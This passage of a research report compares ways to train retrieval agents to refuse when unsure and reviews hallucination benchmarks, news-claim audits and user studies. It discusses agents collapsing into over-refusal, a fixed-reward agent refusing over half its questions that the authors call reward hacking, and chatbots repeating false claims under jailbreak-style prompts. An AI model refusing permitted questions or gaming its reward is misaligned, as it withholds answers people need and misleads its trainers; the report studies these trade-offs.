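Results also varied widely between the question sets behind these averages. At γ = 0.2, accuracy rose slightly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Although the method makes the reward depend on difficulty during training, the agent refused 34.1% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and only 13.7% of those in MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, where it gave wrong answers to 46.8%.

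AWA-RL also estimates whether the agent can usually answer a question, not whether its current search found the evidence. If the agent usually succeeds but one search fails, refusing earns almost nothing, so training still favours a guess. A company that wants answers strictly grounded in evidence would want the agent to refuse in that case.

Having the model imitate examples of refusals was simpler, but the effect was hard to control. When 10% of the imitated sessions ended in refusal, Zhang and colleagues' agent gave 0.5 points fewer correct answers and 10.4 points fewer wrong ones. That is a net gain if a wrong answer does more than about 0.05 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Raising the proportion to 30% didn't increase refusals further. In a similar experiment by Liu and colleagues, though, imitation produced an agent that refused about 60% of questions and got only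 22% right, down from 41%.

### Rewarding refusals only when every attempt fails

BAPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates each question's difficulty during training by having the agent attempt it eight times. Each refusal gets a reward of 0.5 if none of the attempts earns a positive score for correctness, and nothing otherwise.

This condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose the other seven attempts all give answers. Refusing then pays only if all seven are wrong, so it beats answering when

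0.5 × (1 − p)⁷ > p,

or when p is below about 15%. But if the other seven attempts refuse, none of them can be right, so another refusal is certain to earn 0.5 and the threshold rises to 50%. The more the agent refuses, the more questions appear to be beyond its ability. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the conditional reward alone led the agent to refuse 35.2% of questions, and its accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 45.1% after ordinary training.

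BAPO therefore delays the reward. While the agent is learning to search, refusals earn extra reward only if they fall below 5% of attempts, so that the agent doesn't stop refusing altogether. When Liu and colleagues removed this safeguard, the agent stopped refusing and never started again. Once accuracy on a separate set of questions has levelled off for five steps, the reward applies more widely. If a group of attempts contains neither a right answer nor a refusal, the agent gets up to two further rounds. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps and later rose above 25%.

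Even in the later stage, BAPO withholds the reward on questions where the eight attempts give at least four different answers, on the view that the agent is still exploring. This is odd, because disagreement between answers is often a sign that a model doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues treated it as a reason for the model to refuse. Dropping this exception lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and wrong answers by about 2 points.

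The next table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B over four question sets, calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Untrained, prompt allows refusal | 39.1% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary training | 51.7% | 48.4% | 0% |
| BAPO | 50.5% | 35.9% | 13.6% |

Compared with ordinary training, BAPO has a break-even cost of about 0.1. Adding one sentence to the untrained model's prompt does almost as well, at about 0.13, but the effect varies by dataset. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.5%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it fell from 43.0% to 35.5%, a loss of 15 correct answers in 200 questions, and the break-even cost was about 0.5. Liu and colleagues write that the prompt does not sacrifice accuracy, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it did. BAPO's main advantage over the prompt is that the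 agent learns to answer many more questions while still being able to refuse.

The BAPO agent also mostly refuses questions that it would otherwise get wrong. The ordinarily trained 7-billion-parameter agent failed 76.7% of the questions that the BAPO agent refused, even with five tries at each. If the refusals had been random, we would expect its failure rate on those questions to be no higher than its overall 48%. Refusing the answers that the untrained model rated least probable worked less well than the prompt. With 20% refused, only 36.7% of questions got a correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent's confidence is less informative when its answer depends on what the search returned.

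Whether BAPO is the best version depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Liu and colleagues compared it with simpler rewards on the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Points at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% | −9.8 |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% | 6.4 |
| Conditional reward, no delay or exception | 37.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 10.8 |
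| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% | **14.3** |

Liu and colleagues' reliability score ranks BAPO best of the four and the fixed reward worst. At c = 1, the fixed reward is best, and it beats BAPO whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.64 times as much harm as a right one does good. Liu and colleagues call the fixed-reward result "reward hacking", but a company that worries about wrong answers might choose that agent.

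The method in *KARL* resembles BAPO. Refusing earns 1 if no attempt in the group is right and −1 if any is. In the first stage, half the questions use a simple right-or-wrong reward to encourage the model to keep answering. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 38.7% to 42.7% correct and from 55.3% to 16.7% wrong, so it improved whatever the penalty for errors. With Qwen2.5-7B, KARL produced 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong, while the plain reward of 1, 0 and −1 produced 11.9% and 5.1%. At c = 1, the plain reward scores 6.8 points and KARL scores 2.1, although Gao and colleagues' own reliability score rates KARL much higher. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts refusal training to the difficulty of each question, without requiring the developer to set a level of risk.

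### When the plain reward works

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues avoided collapse with the plain reward of 1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on *CRAG* questions with retrieved pages, and also tried other values for refusals. Each break-even cost in the table comes from comparing a row with the one above it.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | – |
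| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | better at any c |
| Refusal worth −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | about 0.2 |
| Refusal worth 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | about 0.15 |
| Refusal worth 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | about 1.7 |

The plain reward probably worked partly because the model had the retrieved pages and got almost half the questions right at the start of training. More of its groups would then have contained a right answer, which makes refusals less likely under this reward. During training, refusals became more common in groups without a right answer and less common in groups with one, as intended. Retrieved pages can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also avoided collapse without them. In that setting, their Qwen2.5-7B refused about two thirds of the questions on *CRAG* but still got 24.9% right. Other training settings probably matter too, as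 the number of questions per step did for Gao and colleagues.

Most of the refusals were on questions that were too hard. On a subset where almost no method produced correct answers, the model trained with a reward of 0 for refusals refused 84.5% of the questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained without credit for refusals got nearly all the questions in this subset wrong.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for a refusal, but they compare the agents using a score in which c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, as it was in training. A reward of 0.5 makes refusing the better choice when the agent's confidence is below 75%, which corresponds to c = 3. With that penalty, the agent trained with 0.5 scores 3.1 points per 100 questions and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6. A developer should therefore first decide how much harm a wrong answer does, then set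 the reward for refusing accordingly.

### Training a model to judge the evidence

All the rewards above depend on whether the final answer is right, so they can teach an agent to give correct answers from memory even when its search found nothing. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the model for judging whether the passages contain the needed evidence.

Half the training examples included the supporting passages among the retrieved text, and the other half left them out. Irrelevant passages filled the gaps, so the model couldn't use the number of passages to tell whether the supporting ones were there. The model earns a reward of 0.5 for the correct format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more by quoting the right sentences and answering correctly. If it is insufficient, the model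 may still offer an answer from memory with a warning, but training doesn't score that answer.

This reward does little to encourage a model to refuse everything. Half the examples are answerable, so a model that always refuses earns 1 point on average. A model that treats every example as answerable also averages 1 point, plus any points for its quotations and answers. A model that correctly judges which examples are answerable earns more than either.

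Zhao and colleagues tested the models on questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and on HotpotQA. A language model graded the results. Any reply that warned of insufficient evidence counted as a refusal, even if it included a guess.

| Model | QASPER: answerable correct | QASPER: unanswerable refused | HotpotQA: answerable correct | HotpotQA: unanswerable refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
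| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| Search-R1, 7B | 61.0% | 33.1% | 78.7% | 47.6% |

After training, Qwen gave about 55 fewer correct answers to QASPER's 1,200 answerable questions and about 82 more correct refusals on its 251 unanswerable ones. The training therefore breaks even if a correct refusal is worth about 0.7 of a correct answer, or 0.14 if the two kinds of question were equally common. These figures don't count any change in wrong answers to answerable questions. On HotpotQA, Qwen improved on both measures. Llama had refused far too often before training. Afterwards, it refused only half as many unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered more than three times as many answerable ones.

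The comparison with Search-R1 is less fair. Search-R1 was trained to search repeatedly, but Zhao and colleagues gave it a single set of passages and counted a request for another search as a refusal. GRACE judges fixed passages and hasn't had to decide when to stop searching. GRACE also needs training examples in which someone has marked the key evidence, about 2,000 for HotpotQA. Wikipedia question sets already include these labels, but a company would have to create them for its own handbook.

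### Small models and public facts

Most of these experiments use models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. Wei and colleagues also trained larger models, but the benefits were smaller. On *CRAG*, their method cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 26.4% to 17.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's correct answers barely changed, going from 58.5% to 57.9%.

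The search experiments mostly use questions about public facts and a fixed copy of Wikipedia. What a model learns from such questions can carry over to other public subjects. After training on Natural Questions, Gao and colleagues' Llama model gave fewer wrong answers to biomedical questions (9.5%, down from 43.9%) and slightly more correct ones. But it answered both sets of questions from memory, so we can't infer from this result how such a model would handle a private handbook, where it has to judge what it finds.

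## Systems in use and the people who use them

Companies rarely publish how they reward refusals when they train a commercial model, but outsiders can count how often the finished model refuses. The leading models differed widely in autumn 2026. Of the factual questions that each model did not answer fully correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 4% wrongly and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 59% wrongly. They refused the others or answered them partly correctly.

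### Leading models without documents

Both figures are hallucination rates from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which tests models without retrieval or other tools. An agent that has searched a handbook and found nothing may behave differently.

The table shows accuracy and hallucination rate. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures, using the fact that accuracy minus the test's net score equals the share of wrong answers. Precision excludes partly correct answers.

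| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | about 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | about 96% |

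Fable has the highest hallucination rate in the table, guessing on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but there are few of those. It gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus, so it is the better choice however heavily wrong answers are penalized. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably similar. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Fable is more accurate. If Astra's accuracy is between Opus's 65% and Fable's 79%, its hallucination rate of 59% means that it gets between 12% and 21% of all questions wrong.

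Carbon gives 21 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable and about 7 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Argon becomes the best of the four when that ratio reaches about 4. Google had released both Gemini models only to selected users when the firm published these results.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can affect how often the model hallucinates. On the leaderboard, Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. In the test by Xie and colleagues, more effort hardly changed how often o4-mini refused, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

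The choice of questions also matters. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. On the old version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon at the same effort setting. On the new version, Argon's accuracy was only two points lower, but its wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%.

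One plausible reason is that a faulty question can make a good answer count as an error. Faulty questions would then account for a larger share of the counted errors of a model that makes few real ones, and fixing the questions would help that model most. Training on published questions is a less likely explanation for the gaps between models. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

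### What changed from one version to the next

On the old version of the test, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right in April 2026. Its net score of 20 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard (percent right minus percent wrong) implies that it got 37% wrong. By September, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong, though the two models ran at differently named effort settings. Because the newer model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, it scores better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

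Google gave up some correct answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones. On the old version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55% right and about 22% wrong, while Argon got 50% right and 7.5% wrong. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.35 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so most users should welcome it.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 7 points more of the questions right than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The share of questions it answered wrongly rose much less, by 2 to 5 points if Opus 4.8 got between 40% and 60% right. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, that is a net gain, although the hallucination rate alone would suggest that the model had become much worse.

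Developers also publish test results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refuses factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no documents. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, so the extra wrong answers must slightly outnumber the extra correct ones. The older model is therefore slightly preferable if a wrong answer is penalized at least as much as a correct one is rewarded.

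*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% right on an internal set of difficult questions and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, about twice the share it was unsure on. Anthropic ran this test without web search too.

System cards are hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If a developer reports the best accuracy from one effort setting and the lowest error rate from another, no user can get both results at the same setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also complained to Fortune that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

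A model's willingness to guess from memory also reveals little about how it answers with tools. GPT-6.1 Sol had a hallucination rate of 54% on the old version of AA-Omniscience, and GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55% on the new one. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests how well models answer questions about code. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to answers that leave out key facts, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

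### When chatbots stopped declining news questions

Chatbots with web search are closer to the agents in this report, and one series of audits covers a period in which they almost completely stopped refusing. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. It tests each chatbot on ten false claims, using three prompts for each claim (Euronews, 2025). One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A reply can repeat the claim, refute it or give no real answer.

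NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while replies that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" that came with live web search.

Correct replies also rose, from 51% to 65%, which the title omits. This assumes that all replies other than non-responses and false claims were refutations, as in NewsGuard's monthly audits. Of the 31 percentage points that used to be non-responses, 14 became refutations and 17 became false claims. Going back to the cautious chatbots of 2024 would therefore be better if a false claim does more than 14/17 (about 0.8) as much harm as a refutation does good. This is probably the case for news, where a reader may pass a false claim on to others. But NewsGuard's own "fail rate", which counts non-responses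 and false claims equally, fell from 49% to 35% over the same year.

It is much less clear that the loss of refusals caused the false claims. The monthly results for 2025 don't show a steady exchange of one for the other:

| Audit | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

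The June figures come from 330 replies that NewsGuard (2025) collected from 11 chatbots, and the next row comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Non-responses and false claims both fell between June and July. The rise in false claims from July to August is almost as large as the rise over the whole year. NewsGuard selects new claims for each audit, and some are harder to check than others. The June set included claims about the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, topics on which rumours can spread before reporters establish the facts.

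Differences between chatbots also point to causes other than refusal. For August 2025, TechBriefly (2025) lists false-claim rates from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's Pi. With 30 prompts per chatbot, that is 3 false replies for Claude and 17 for Pi, a gap too large to be chance. Refusal rates can't explain the gap, because none of the chatbots in that audit refused.

Perplexity repeated none of the false claims put to it in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half. The quality of the pages it found might explain the decline, since people who spread false stories also publish web pages that a search tool can retrieve. The arrival of web search can't explain it, because Perplexity had offered search from the start.

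Some of the non-responses in 2024 may also have been safety refusals of the malicious prompts, and such refusals have little bearing on whether a handbook agent should answer "not found". NewsGuard continued the audits with 11 chatbots in January 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28%, about the same as in June 2025.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined ordinary news questions instead of planted falsehoods. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants almost never declined to answer. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies and major accuracy problems in 20%. Many of the other problems concerned sources, such as missing or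 misleading citations. Making the assistants refuse more often would not necessarily fix those, because a correct answer can have a bad citation.

### Rules that apply in only one place

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined mistakes that resemble the Lisbon agent's. Fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

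The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. They did worse where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several gave one answer for the whole UK, so a user in Scotland could receive a rule that applies only in England. They also presented old policies and figures as current.

"Not found" would be the wrong response to most of these questions, because official sources answer them. The chatbot needs to ask where the user lives or give the rule for each nation. If a developer strengthened the instruction to refuse instead, the chatbot could easily withhold correct answers from people who had only left out their location.

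The daily repetition is useful because an answer that changes from Sunday to Monday, when the facts haven't, is a sign that the chatbot should have been less sure. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues uses the same idea. But repetition can't detect an outdated figure that the chatbot gives every day.

### Legal research tools

The commercial products most similar to the handbook agent are tools that search a private collection. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of them on 202 legal questions (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They separated false answers from incomplete ones, a category that included refusals and replies without adequate support from a source.

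Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and gave false answers to about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI held back far more often than Lexis+ AI, giving incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, but it also gave false answers to about 17%.

Ask Practical Law AI might still have given many more false answers if it had refused less, because it searches a narrower library of guides and will often find nothing relevant. To find out, someone would have to run the tool on the same questions and the same library, with and without permission to refuse. Customers can't usually do that, because the vendor controls the instructions, the search and the model. Comparing different products doesn't isolate the effect of refusing either, because a product that refuses more than its rival almost always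 differs from it in other ways too.

LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters, which makes the other two tools, have had years to change them, so the 2024 rates are historical. A newer legal benchmark also uses different scoring. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, supplied 120 private tasks for it in 24 areas of practice, and Artificial Analysis checks each finished document against the task's source material. A document that contains a material hallucination earns nothing, even if it meets every other requirement.

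Under this rule, one doubtful sentence can lose an otherwise good document all its credit. Suppose a draft would pass without a particular citation, and the agent is 90% sure that the citation is real. Including it adds a 10% chance of losing all the credit and gains nothing. If the draft would fail anyway, an invented citation doesn't change the result, though a real client would probably object to one in either draft.

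### How people respond to doubt and refusal

In all these audits, the researchers judge the replies, but a reply's effect on its reader depends on whether the reader believes it and what they do next. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often, had less confidence in it and got more of the questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

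People respond to a warning, and its exact wording matters, but the experiment leaves open whether an employee will notice the same warning the hundredth time.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people tend to overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy more reliably. A long, fluent wrong answer can therefore do more harm than a short one with the same mistake.

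Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied refusals in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People classified wildlife photographs that an AI system had passed on to them because its own prediction was unreliable. The researchers varied whether people were told that the system had declined to decide, and whether they saw its prediction. People did best when they knew the system had declined but didn't see its prediction.

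This supports a plain "not found" over "not found, but my guess is 16 weeks", at least when the reader can examine the evidence, as everyone in that experiment could with the photograph in front of them. An employee who asks about leave may have no evidence to examine, and then even a doubtful lead could be useful. Neither experiment had people choose between an agent that refuses and one that is sometimes wrong, so they don't provide a value for the error cost, though they show which parts of it depend on the reader.

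A simple model makes those parts explicit. Suppose a reader gains 1 point for ending up with the truth and loses h points for ending up believing something false. The reader believes a right answer with probability b and a wrong one with probability a. A reader who gets a refusal or doesn't believe the answer looks elsewhere, which is worth r points on average after subtracting the effort.

Compared with a refusal, a right answer then gains b(1 − r) on average, and a wrong one loses a(h + r). Dividing the loss by the gain gives the error cost:

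c = (a/b) × (h + r)/(1 − r).

Take h = 2 and a reader who believes right and wrong answers equally often, so that a/b = 1. If the reader has nowhere else to look (r = 0), the error penalty is 2 and the agent should answer when it is more than 67% sure. If looking elsewhere is worth half a point, the penalty is 5 and the threshold is 83%. If a helpful colleague in human resources makes it worth 0.8, the penalty is 14 and the threshold is 93%. Guessing at a parental leave figure is therefore a worse choice in an office with a good human resources department, because an employee who gets a refusal there loses little.

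In this model, a warning lowers the error cost only if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. If it halves their belief in both, a/b stays at 1 and the error cost doesn't change. If they still believe 80% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones, the error cost halves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the first-person warning raised people's accuracy, so it must have prevented more mistakes than it caused on those questions. An agent that attaches the same warning to every answer doesn't help readers tell which ones to doubt.

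The value of a refusal also depends on how people read it. If employees take "not found" to mean that the company grants no leave, some will stop looking and miss leave they are entitled to. If this lowers r to −0.5, the error cost in the example falls to 1, and an answer that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong becomes better than a refusal. A reply such as "I couldn't find a rule for Portugal in the handbook; human resources in Lisbon can tell you" avoids that misreading and directs the employee to someone who can answer.
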